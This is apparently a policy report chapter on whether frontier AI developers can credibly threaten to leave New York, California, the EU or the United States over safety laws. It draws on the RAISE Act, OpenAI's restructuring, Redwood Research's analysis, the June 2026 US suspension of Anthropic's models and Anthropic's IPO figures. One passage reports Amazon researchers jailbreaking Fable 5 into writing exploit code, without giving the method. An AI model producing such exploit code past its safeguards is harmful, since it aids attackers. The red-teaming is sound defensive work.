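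The prediction about open models is the easiest to believe of those made about state laws. Meta had already excluded Europeans from its licence for some Llama models, and a developer that gives a model away loses no direct sales by excluding a state. New York companies would have had alternatives, though worse ones. The AI Alliance itself expected them to pay for a closed model or use an outdated open one.

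Some critics of the New York bill warned that companies might not offer their models in the state at all. The Decoder's *New York may soon require AI giants to publish safety protocols* does not name these critics, and notes that OpenAI, Google and Meta had not commented publicly on the bill. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state Assembly, thought a withdrawal unlikely because New York had the third-largest economy of any state and leaving would make little economic sense.

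Bores was referring to V, the profit a developer would give up. New York produces roughly 8% of American output, so a developer with $20 billion of US revenue might lose $1.6 billion a year in sales, before counting national customers who left because they couldn't use its products in New York. By leaving, it would avoid having to write and publish a safety plan, assess its models' risks and report serious incidents.

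In August 2025 the sponsors added a second argument. Gounardes (2025), in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, joined Bores in pointing out that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others had agreed to follow the EU's Code of Practice. Companies that had accepted similar duties in Europe could hardly call them unworkable in New York. They also had less reason to fear New York setting a precedent, because the EU already had.

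Opponents of the bill put their money into lobbying. One industry campaign group had spent at least $300,000 that year fighting AI regulation in the state, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Hirschman would have expected companies to lobby in a market too valuable to leave.

### What became of the laws

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed a similar kind of law, SB 53, that September. SB 53's main duties require the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*). It also protects whistleblowers who work for those developers.

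| Law | Main changes from earlier drafts or bills | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Lost a new regulatory agency and criminal penalties | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Left out SB 1047's shutdown duty and yearly audit | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Left out the shutdown duty, then moved closer to SB 53 before signature, with lower fines | Takes effect in January 2027 |
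| Illinois SB 315 | Brought back a yearly audit, from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

New York's sponsors wrote a narrower bill than SB 1047 from the start. Besides the shutdown duty, they left out the new government body and public computing cluster, Government Technology reported. The final Act resembles SB 53 so closely that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes it as harmonising with California's rules instead of adding to a patchwork. The similarity reduced the cost of complying with a second state's law, and so reduced any reason to avoid New York.

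New York did add a new oversight office with power to make rules, housed within the Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The firm also lists a yearly independent audit among the Act's duties. That requirement seems to have been dropped, because *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls Illinois's law the first in any state to require one.

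No frontier developer appears to have moved its headquarters out of California or withheld a model from Californians because of SB 53. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reported in August that Google was concentrating its AI leadership in Mountain View, California, and that senior figures had moved there, including Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads work on its Gemini models. The same month, PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Fuel California’s Record-Setting Investment Surge* (2026) described a historic wave of investment in the state.

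Investment might have been higher without the law, and a boom this large would hide a modest loss. But if a safety law were going to drive much of the industry out of California, some sign of it should have appeared within eleven months. The record is weaker evidence about what SB 1047 would have done, because that bill's stricter duties never took effect. It provides no evidence yet about New York or Illinois, although no developer seems to be preparing to leave either state.

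The duties that developers avoided in 2024 may return. Hashim and colleagues reported on 20 November 2026 that California had unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI labs. These would intrude much further into a developer's work than a requirement to publish a safety plan, so they would be a harder test of whether companies stay. The sponsors of state AI safety laws don't seem worried about driving companies away. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, Wiener, Bores and the Illinois representative Daniel Didech asked leading companies to agree to pace their development until safety research catches up.

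### OpenAI's restructuring

The most serious report that a frontier developer might leave California concerned OpenAI's corporate restructuring, not a safety law. In 2025 OpenAI, which was controlled by a non-profit, wanted to turn its business into a more conventional for-profit company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were examining the plan, and a coalition of labour and non-profit groups opposed it.

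In September *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed moving out of California. SFist (2025) describes this as a "last-ditch" option in case the state blocked the company's restructuring. Outlook Business reported that about $19 billion of investment depended on the restructuring and that OpenAI denied it was actively planning to move.

If OpenAI had left California, Delaware's attorney general could still have objected, and California's would probably have claimed continuing authority over the charitable assets OpenAI had built up there. The company would also have had to persuade its researchers to move when Anthropic, Google and Meta could offer them jobs in the Bay Area.

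But the possibility of leaving seems to have helped OpenAI somewhat in the negotiations. In October Sam Altman assured California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the company would stay and expand in the state. Asianet Newsable, citing a later report in *The Wall Street Journal*, says this was one of several assurances that helped the plan go through. On 27 October Bonta and OpenAI signed a memorandum stating that the non-profit would keep control of the new company (California Attorney General, 2025).

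It is hard to say who gave way, because OpenAI completed its restructuring while California kept a large employer and obtained conditions on how the company would operate. OpenAI's promise to stay would have mattered to Bonta only if he thought the company might leave, and he may have thought so even though OpenAI publicly denied having plans to leave.

### Whether a developer could leave the country

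A developer is free to move from California to Texas, but the federal government could stop it from leaving the country. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, published by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that the president would have both the power and the motive to do so. The paper considers a company trying to escape American control altogether. Such a company would need to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it, because renting computers from Amazon or Microsoft would leave it subject to US government orders.

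The first obstacle to leaving the country is chips. Microsoft, Amazon and Google supply most of the data centres that frontier developers use, and have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States. Advanced AI chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, which treat taking a controlled item out of the country as an export even if nobody sells it. The president could therefore block the move without a new law from Congress.

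A developer could not smuggle its chips out either. Smugglers often move a few thousand at a time, but a frontier developer would need to move millions. Moving even one million in batches of 3,000 would take more than 330 shipments. If the company left its chips behind and tried to buy new ones abroad, the US government could press the manufacturers to refuse, since they depend on American equipment and software.

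The second obstacle is financial. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, once he has declared an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Leaving would almost certainly involve transactions of this kind, such as leasing a foreign data centre. If the president used these powers against the company, any international bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would have to avoid it, and the company would struggle to pay its staff.

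The model's weights would be the easiest asset to carry. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at a common precision, which fits on a portable drive. Redwood responds that taking weights abroad against a government order would be a crime and hard to hide. If a company with few chips suddenly had a very capable model, people would guess where it came from.

Redwood expects the government to use these powers because officials in both parties want to keep AI in the country. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called American dominance in AI a "national security imperative". The Biden administration had adopted a rule, since rescinded, that would have made companies keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

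The Trump administration has been more relaxed about chip exports, but Redwood thinks it would treat a departing developer differently. Selling chips abroad makes money for American companies, and the government can stop the sales later, but it would be much harder to bring back a developer that had left. In June 2026 the government also restricted foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models, so it has been willing to control where frontier AI goes.

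### Objections

A developer might try to leave slowly, by building each new data centre and hiring its next researchers abroad, so that the president never had a single departure to block. Some of this is already happening. OpenAI announced data-centre projects in Norway and the United Arab Emirates in 2025, and Constantin (2026), in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*, described American AI companies taking record amounts of office space in London.

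A company with offices in London would still be subject to the US government's authority, however, and American export rules still apply to chips after they reach Norway or the Gulf. The government could refuse to license the next shipment as soon as it became worried. Redwood Research also expects a gradual move to cause a political backlash, though it says it found no good estimates of where every frontier developer's computing power is. The argument would be weaker if one of those developers already had half of its chips abroad.

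A threat to build the next data centre abroad is easier to believe than a threat to leave, because each project is small compared with the company and the US government has approved some foreign projects. The United States would lose some construction work, tax revenue and control, but the developer would remain an American company.

The law is less certain than Redwood suggests, particularly for IEEPA. The act requires a threat that comes mainly from abroad, and an American company leaving because of an American law does not obviously fit. The act also bars the president from restricting "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok in 2020. A developer could argue that the exception also covers a model's weights.

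In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs Trump had imposed under the same act. Redwood considers that case different because tariffs are taxes rather than outright restrictions. The distinction is reasonable, but the ruling shows that the courts will limit how broadly a president can interpret the act.

These doubts matter less for chips, because export controls rest on a separate law that does not require an emergency. A freeze could still hurt a developer that eventually won in court. Banks and cloud companies would comply on the day the president announced it, and the developer could lose many of its customers and staff before a judge ruled.

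Another government might still welcome the company. The Gulf states have money and energy, Britain and France have many AI researchers, and any of them would gain a great deal from hosting a frontier developer. But none of them can make the most advanced chips without American technology, and the US government has put pressure on allies before. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU told European companies not to comply with them. Many large companies left Iran anyway to keep their access to American banks.

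It is harder to stop the people from leaving. Redwood accepts that individuals could leave with their private money, but doubts that they could compete with their former company using only what they remember. Anthropic's history gives some reason to question this, since its founders left OpenAI, started again, and caught up within a few years. However, they had American investors and American cloud computing, and a group that went abroad in defiance of the government would have neither.

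The argument is least certain about political will, because these powers matter only if a president chooses to use them. A president who disliked a safety law might sympathise with a company trying to escape it, but the company would do better to ask him to veto the law or enforce it weakly than to ask for permission to leave.

### What this means for federal safety law

A developer could not escape most federal safety laws by leaving the country, just as it could not have avoided SB 1047 by moving to Austin. If Congress required safety tests for every model sold in the United States, a developer in Toronto could avoid them only by giving up its American customers. The American market is large enough that threats to relocate over such laws would fail, however the courts rule on IEEPA.

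Redwood's argument matters more for rules about training. Suppose Congress limited the computing power a company could use to train one model. A developer might want to train a larger model abroad and sell access to it in the United States. Export controls would make it hard to assemble the chips there, and Congress could close this loophole by applying the limit to any model Americans can use.

Hashim and colleagues reported in November that Representative Lori Trahan had released an updated version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would set a national minimum for AI rules and recognise a new category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that improve themselves. Developers who dislike the bill can argue that it would slow them down and help their Chinese competitors. That could be true even if no company left, so legislators need to judge it separately from any threat to relocate.

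The same powers would stop a developer from escaping either a useful law or a harmful one. Redwood Research lists democratic backsliding among the reasons a company might want to leave, and cites the government's threats to cut Anthropic off from defence contracts in a dispute over how the military could use its models. If the president can freeze a frontier developer's chips and bank accounts, the developer lacks the mobility that Montesquieu valued and would have to rely on courts, elections and public opinion for protection.

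## June 2026: access to Anthropic's strongest models suspended

The US government has already used export controls against a frontier developer, though not to stop it from moving abroad. On 12 June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers worldwide. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Nobody had made an exit threat, but for almost three weeks Europeans had no access to Anthropic's best models, as would happen if a developer carried out such a threat.

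### What the order required

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, especially against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, to find weaknesses in software through a programme called Project Glasswing.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday and covered any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own employees. The order was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Its central demand, quoted by News Times (2026), was that Anthropic apply for a licence before any export of the models, including "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to foreigners on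 American soil. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulations' definition of a foreign national excludes lawful residents of the United States, so the order did not cover all non-citizens. Unlike a German in Berlin, a German living in Boston with a green card could legally have kept using Fable 5.

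Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Checking people as they logged in might not have been enough, because companies might also have to control requests that software sends automatically, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). For example, a bank in Chicago might have an internal tool that passes questions from its staff in Bangalore to Claude.

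### It was not a departure from Europe

Some European coverage gave a different impression. The headline of Euronews' *'Wake-up call'* (2026) described Europe as reacting to "Anthropic halting access", and a hurried reader could think the company had chosen to do so. Bertuzzi (2026), in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, correctly blamed the US government but wrote that Anthropic had cut off "all non-US users". In fact, Americans also lost access to the two models, and Europeans kept access to all of Anthropic's others, including Claude Opus 4.8.

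CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive "did not order a general public shutdown". Anthropic itself chose to cut off Americans too, because it could not separate them from everyone else. Europeans would have lost access even if Americans had kept it.

Anthropic also objected publicly, saying that the government had described only a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, and that recalling models on such grounds would "essentially halt all new model deployments" in the industry. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration said that Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had not responded seriously. Both sides agree that the government issued the order, though they disagree about whether it was justified.

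### How the models came back

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to selected partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Government allows access for a list of approved organisations |
| 30 June | Government lifts the controls | Government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Customers worldwide | A set of US organisations |
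| 10 September | Customers worldwide | European Commission confirms access for the EU's cybersecurity agency |

The controls lasted 18 days. The jailbreak came from Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

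Lutnick attached conditions. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Anthropic agreed to find and fix security problems, tell the government about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models. In its announcement, the company also promised officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and staff and computing power for government testing.

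The government's reasons for relenting are unclear. Anthropic had fixed the specific fault, and White House adviser David Sacks had said from the start that the administration hoped Fable would return to general release, as InfoQ (2026) reported. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had also asked for an end to the restrictions.

The legal basis was doubtful. Export rules cover the "release" of technology, but a person who sends Claude a question gets an answer without seeing the model's weights. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to cloud computing, which regulators have treated as a service outside the rules. The government would probably reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on Claude's answers, so access gives away some of the technology. A customer sued on 23 June, but Anthropic negotiated instead.

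Anthropic had also complied on the evening it received the letter, which supports Redwood's expectation that companies would obey first and argue later if a president used emergency powers to stop one from moving abroad. Officials can act just as quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

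### What customers did

Accounts of disruption are mostly anecdotes. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5, but no one has published a count of those affected or an estimate of what the interruption cost them. Few users can have come to depend on a model that was three days old, and the research firm Forrester reportedly judged Anthropic's direct losses limited for that reason.

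The most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can choose among hundreds of competing models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, calculated weekly market shares from OpenRouter's data. The table also shows the traffic those shares imply for Anthropic, in trillions of tokens (short pieces of text).

| Week | All traffic | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's traffic |
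|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June, before Fable 5 | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 |
| 9–15 June, release and order | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 |
| 16–22 June | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 |
| 23–29 June | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 |

The post concludes that Anthropic lost customers mainly to GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, whose share it puts at zero before the order and 6.7% by the end of June. (The zero can't be right, since the post's own daily figures give an older GLM model nearly 2% of traffic in early June.)

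The daily figures suggest that GLM's traffic rose because of a new model, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai announced on 16 June, four days after the order. In the three full days between the two events, GLM's traffic was below its usual level of 63 billion tokens a day. It rose to 262 billion on the day of the announcement. Developers who had lost Fable 5 evidently did not move to GLM in large numbers until there was a better version to try. Anthropic's traffic in late June was still about 20% higher than before Fable 5 was released, so many of its users probably went back to older Claude models.

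OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so their behavior is a poor guide to how a hospital or an insurer would respond. Among businesses that buy AI through the payments company Ramp, the share paying for platforms that offer open-weight models (ones anybody can download and run) rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, according to Fortune (2026). That increase began months before the order, and price is enough to explain much of it. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a million tokens of output cost $50 from Fable 5 and $3.48 from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

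There is even less evidence that customers changed their contracts. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every tool that could call a restricted model, prepare to reroute it and review their arrangements with suppliers, but no customer appears to have announced that it rewrote a contract because of the suspension.

The suspension seems to have done little lasting damage to Anthropic's expected value. FutureSearch, which forecasts company valuations, found that the order worsened its worst-case forecasts for Anthropic but hardly changed its central estimate, and that at least half of the worst-case damage disappeared once the controls ended. Anthropic still warned in its stock-market listing prospectus of "significant reputational harm" from similar future government actions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

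### Europe's response

On 14 June Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's spokesman for technological sovereignty, said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". He also called security risks from powerful models a shared challenge, and did not threaten to retaliate. The Commission presented the episode as another reason to strengthen technological sovereignty, by which it means Europe's ability to run essential technology without depending on other countries.

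The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, wrote in *Dependence Day?* that the "kill switch" had become real. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said another country could unplug a nation that relied on it for technology. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports similar reactions from Finland and Germany, where politicians wanted Europe to build its own systems or pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Australia.

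The Commission had already published its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the order. The package aims for €422 billion of investment in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software over ten years, and would triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission has not confirmed who will pay. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement for European control. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble".

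The order may have made the package easier to pass, but there is no clear sign that it led to new spending or procurement. Other apparent responses also predate the order. Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported around the start of June that the French bank BNP Paribas had expanded its partnership with Mistral.

Former British security minister Tom Tugendhat used the episode to criticise Britain's approach to regulation for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI. British safety rules played no part in the loss of Fable 5, but his reaction shows how a cutoff can weaken support for such rules even when the developer's home government caused it. The Commission drew nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that its existing AI and cybersecurity laws would help Europe manage the risks on its own terms.

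### The EU's wait for Mythos

European officials had been asking for access to Mythos since April, when Anthropic announced an earlier version and gave it to a limited group of organisations. Finance ministers and the European Central Bank wanted to know what the model had found in software that European banks use. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to get access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

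Anthropic told the Commission at the end of May that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The Commission confirmed more than three months later, on 10 September, that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it.

American controls explain only part of that wait. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that in early June the two sides were still discussing how to guarantee "secure access" at the European end. The order then made access illegal for 18 days. When the order ended, Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations and said it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners. It is not public whether ENISA's access needed approval from officials in Washington, or when they gave it.

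OpenAI was much faster. ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Anthropic had a better reason to be slow, since it has never made Mythos generally available.

Pressure from the Commission might also have influenced the outcome. Regnier had said in the spring that the Commission would use its AI Act powers to obtain Mythos if necessary, and those powers took effect on 2 August. Neither side has said whether this made a difference.

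ENISA still did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* cites an insider who said Britain's AI Security Institute did not get it either. If that is right, the AI Act is unlikely to be the reason, because the Act does not apply in Britain.

The controls could have caused a worse problem if they had lasted into August. The Commission could then have demanded that Anthropic let European inspectors examine Mythos 5 while the US government forbade it. Anthropic would have had to disobey one of them, even if it was willing to comply with the AI Act.

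### Will the next exit threat be more frightening?

Before June, European officials could only guess what losing a leading model overnight would be like. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe's dependence was "something that we have always known, but never really felt". A government that has felt this dependence may raise its estimate of D, the damage from withdrawal, and so concede more readily the next time a company threatens to leave.

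But a cutoff also gives customers a reason to arrange substitutes, which reduce D. In the earlier example, the government should concede once it puts the chance of withdrawal above one in eight. If substitutes halve the damage, that threshold rises to one in four. Substitutes also make leaving more expensive for the developer. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab similarly argued that controlling access may give the United States leverage now but push its allies to depend on it less later.

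The two effects work at different speeds, because fear spreads in a day and data centres take years to build. If a developer threatened in 2027 to leave, the French and German politicians who want a European frontier model would still not have one.

If only one company left the EU over a safety law, though, its customers wouldn't need a European model. A software firm in Munich that used Anthropic's models could switch to OpenAI's or Google's. It would have far fewer alternatives if the US government restricted several developers at once. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that in late June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. The most obvious replacement for Fable 5 was therefore also hard to get.

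Open-weight models offer better protection against both dangers, because nobody can remotely switch off a copy that a customer runs on its own computers. The strongest ones are Chinese, and some European customers would not accept them. DeepSeek also estimated that it was three to six months behind the frontier, a gap that matters a great deal for finding software flaws but very little for summarising insurance claims.

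The June suspension was a mild test of how much harm an exit would do. Customers lost a new model for less than three weeks and could still use its predecessor. The lack of measured harm suggests that a short delay to a new model does little damage, so governments have little reason to fear a threat of that kind. The suspension is poor evidence about a full exit, in which European companies would lose every model from a developer after building their products on them for years.

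### What a developer cannot promise

Even if Anthropic signed a ten-year contract to serve Europe, the US government could still make it stop at short notice. When Lutnick let some organisations use Mythos 5 again, he reserved the right to change the list of permitted organisations "at any time". A frontier developer therefore can't fully guarantee that it will keep serving a country, even if that country's government weakens a safety law to keep it.

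This changes when the EU should concede to an exit threat. Suppose EU officials think there is a 20% chance of losing a developer's models: a 15% chance that the company leaves over a rule and a 5% chance that Washington cuts off access whatever the EU does. Dropping the rule removes only the 15%. If losing the models would do 400 units of damage, dropping the rule prevents an expected 60 units (15% of 400), so the EU should keep a rule that brings 70 units of benefit. Officials who counted the whole 20% would expect to prevent 80 units and would drop the rule by mistake.

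Developers are not entirely free to leave either. No export control forces a company to sell in Europe, but the US government wants its allies to build on American technology and formed an alliance called Pax Silica partly for that purpose. A developer that left the EU would undermine that policy while needing the same government's permission to release its next model abroad. During a trade dispute, however, the administration might encourage the developer to leave. European officials judging whether a developer's threat is credible therefore have to consider what the US government wants as well as what the company would gain.

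## What complying and leaving would cost a frontier developer

Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 and amended the filing a week later. Outsiders can use both documents to put rough figures into the inequality c + k > V + r, but they must guess how much of the company's business is in Europe or New York. On plausible guesses, today's safety duties would have to cost more than twice a deliberately high estimate before leaving either market would be more profitable than staying.

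### Where the revenue comes from

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Four quarters at that rate would bring in about $68 billion. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, estimates that the annual rate had reached $80 billion by the end of October. The examples below use the lower figure because it is based on the company's accounts.

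About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网. That third covers all foreign markets, including Britain, Japan and India. If the EU supplies 12% of total revenue, a little over a third of the foreign share, the EU market is worth about $8.2 billion a year to Anthropic.

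If New York's share of Anthropic's US sales matches its 8% share of American output, Anthropic sells about $3.6 billion a year there. The figure may be higher because the state has many banks and law firms.

### How much of a lost sale would be profit

The profit at stake in one market (V) can differ widely from the company's average profit. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, or about three cents per dollar of sales on average. But it would still have most of its research costs if it left Europe.

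One estimate is that a developer leaving Europe would lose 15 cents of profit per dollar of revenue there. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's adjusted operating margin for the quarter, which excludes stock-based pay and charitable donations, was 15%. Applying that margin to Europe assumes that leaving would also eliminate Europe's share of the research budget, so the estimate is probably too low.

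A middle estimate is 40 cents of each lost dollar. Computing took about 58% of revenue in the third quarter, by Sacra's figures. If all of that spending shrank in line with sales, about 42 cents of each lost dollar would be left to cover everything else. The remainder would be somewhat smaller because Amazon and Google keep about 16 cents of each dollar that Anthropic sells through their clouds, according to 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. On the other hand, the 58% includes spending on training, which would not shrink.

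The high estimate, 80 cents, assumes that Anthropic could cancel hardly any of its spending on computing. In an earlier draft of the filing, Anthropic planned to spend $518 billion on computing over a decade. About 80% of that is in contracts that Anthropic can't cancel or must pay for even if it doesn't use the computing, according to *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026).

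At the moment, however, Anthropic would not be left with idle machines if it stopped serving Europeans. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on computing that it rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. It could give the Europeans' share of the chips to other customers and rent less. This makes the middle estimate more realistic than the high one for now. V will rise as the long-term capacity arrives, because Anthropic will then have to pay for the chips whether or not it has customers for them. Payments of $69.8 billion fall due in the year after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic has plenty of cash, but with bills that large it has little reason to give up its European revenue.

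#### A developer that loses money

A developer may lose money in a market today and still have good reason to stay, because its revenue can grow quickly. In 2025 Anthropic made an operating loss of $8 billion across all its markets, on revenue of $4.6 billion. In the first nine months of 2026 its revenue was more than seven times the total for 2025, and its operating loss fell to $1.3 billion.

Suppose a developer's European business, before compliance costs, loses $800 million in the first year, breaks even in the second and earns $2 billion in each of the next three. At a discount rate of 15% a year, those five years are worth about $2.8 billion today. Leaving would pay only if compliance cost more than about $820 million a year, though on the first year's results alone, leaving would look better even if compliance were free.

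A developer could try to leave for the bad years and return for the good ones, but its customers might not wait. 龙 notes that most of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract. Those who stay tend to buy much more. The filing reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers as a group were spending roughly nine times what they had a year earlier. That pace can't last, but it makes this year's European sales a poor guide to what Anthropic would lose by leaving.

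Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, because the company is a public benefit corporation, its directors must also balance shareholders' interests against its mission and the people its conduct affects. Anthropic might therefore accept a costly safety rule that it agreed with, or refuse a cheap one that it thought dangerous.

### Who says compliance is expensive

Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, argues that the Act puts "significant compliance costs" on American firms because they supply most of the models and high-risk systems that Europeans use. She wrote the paper for ITIF, a Washington think tank whose funders include large technology companies. She gives figures for fines and market shares but does not estimate the cost of compliance.

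European companies have complained too. In DW's *Europe's AI bosses sound warning on soaring compliance costs* (2024), Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby group DigitalEurope, said that a company in Europe now spends more on compliance than on research and development. She was referring to all EU rules combined and speaking for 45,000 firms, many of them small. Her claim can't be close to true of Anthropic, which spent $9.9 billion on computing in a single quarter.

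Two 2021 estimates of the Act's costs do not cover the duties for frontier models, which the European Commission had not yet proposed. A study for the Commission, which wanted the law to pass, put the cost of setting up a quality-management system for high-risk products at up to €330,000. The Center for Data Innovation, an affiliate of ITIF, predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years.

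A rough estimate of the cost of those duties can start from staff and computing. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports stock-based pay of $2.2 billion for about 5,300 employees in the first half of 2026. Annualized, that is about $830,000 per employee, so $1.25 million per employee should cover salary as well.

Having 200 people work full-time on the EU's safety duties would cost $250 million a year. Computing for tests would cost another $250 million, about 0.6% of Anthropic's computing bill, for a total of $500 million. Having 40 people work on New York's lighter duties would cost $50 million, and the same estimate would apply to California's similar law, SB 53.

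Both figures are deliberate overestimates. Anthropic has had its own safety framework since 2023 and tests its models for its own reasons, so a law adds only the work the company would not otherwise have done.

### The European Union and New York, worked through

The table sets the precedent cost (k) and the further losses from leaving (r) at zero. A developer then gains by leaving if compliance costs more than the profit at stake, so the figures in the three profit rows are also the break-even compliance costs.

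| Per year | European Union | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $8.2 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Profit at stake, at 15 cents per dollar | $1.2 billion | $540 million |
| Profit at stake, at 40 cents per dollar | $3.3 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Profit at stake, at 80 cents per dollar | $6.6 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Assumed cost of complying | $500 million | $50 million |
| Maximum fine | About $1.5 billion in 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

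At the middle margin, Anthropic would gain by leaving only if the EU's safety duties cost more than six times the assumed $500 million. At the lowest margin, they would have to cost about two and a half times that $500 million. The break-even cost depends more on the margin than on the EU's share of revenue. If the EU supplied only 8% of revenue, the break-even cost at the middle margin would still be about $2.2 billion.

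The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI or Google. At the middle margin, each $1 billion of European revenue justifies up to $400 million of compliance costs. A developer with only $1 billion of European sales and the full $500 million of costs should therefore leave, which makes a newcomer's threat more believable than a market leader's. Lawmakers can deal with this by exempting small developers or requiring less of them.

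#### What fines change

The EU limits fines to 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, so the limit rises quickly for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Based on its 2025 revenue, a fine in 2026 could not exceed about $140 million. If revenue in the last quarter of 2026 matches the third, the year's total will be about $50 billion and the limit in 2027 will be $1.5 billion.

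Besides complying or leaving, a company can stay and break the rule, and a fine matters only to a company that does this. If compliance costs $500 million and the fine is $1.5 billion, a developer that cared only about money would break the rule whenever it thought the chance of a full fine was below one in three. Weak enforcement is therefore more likely to lead companies to break the rule than to leave. New York's maximum fine is too small to be a reason to leave.

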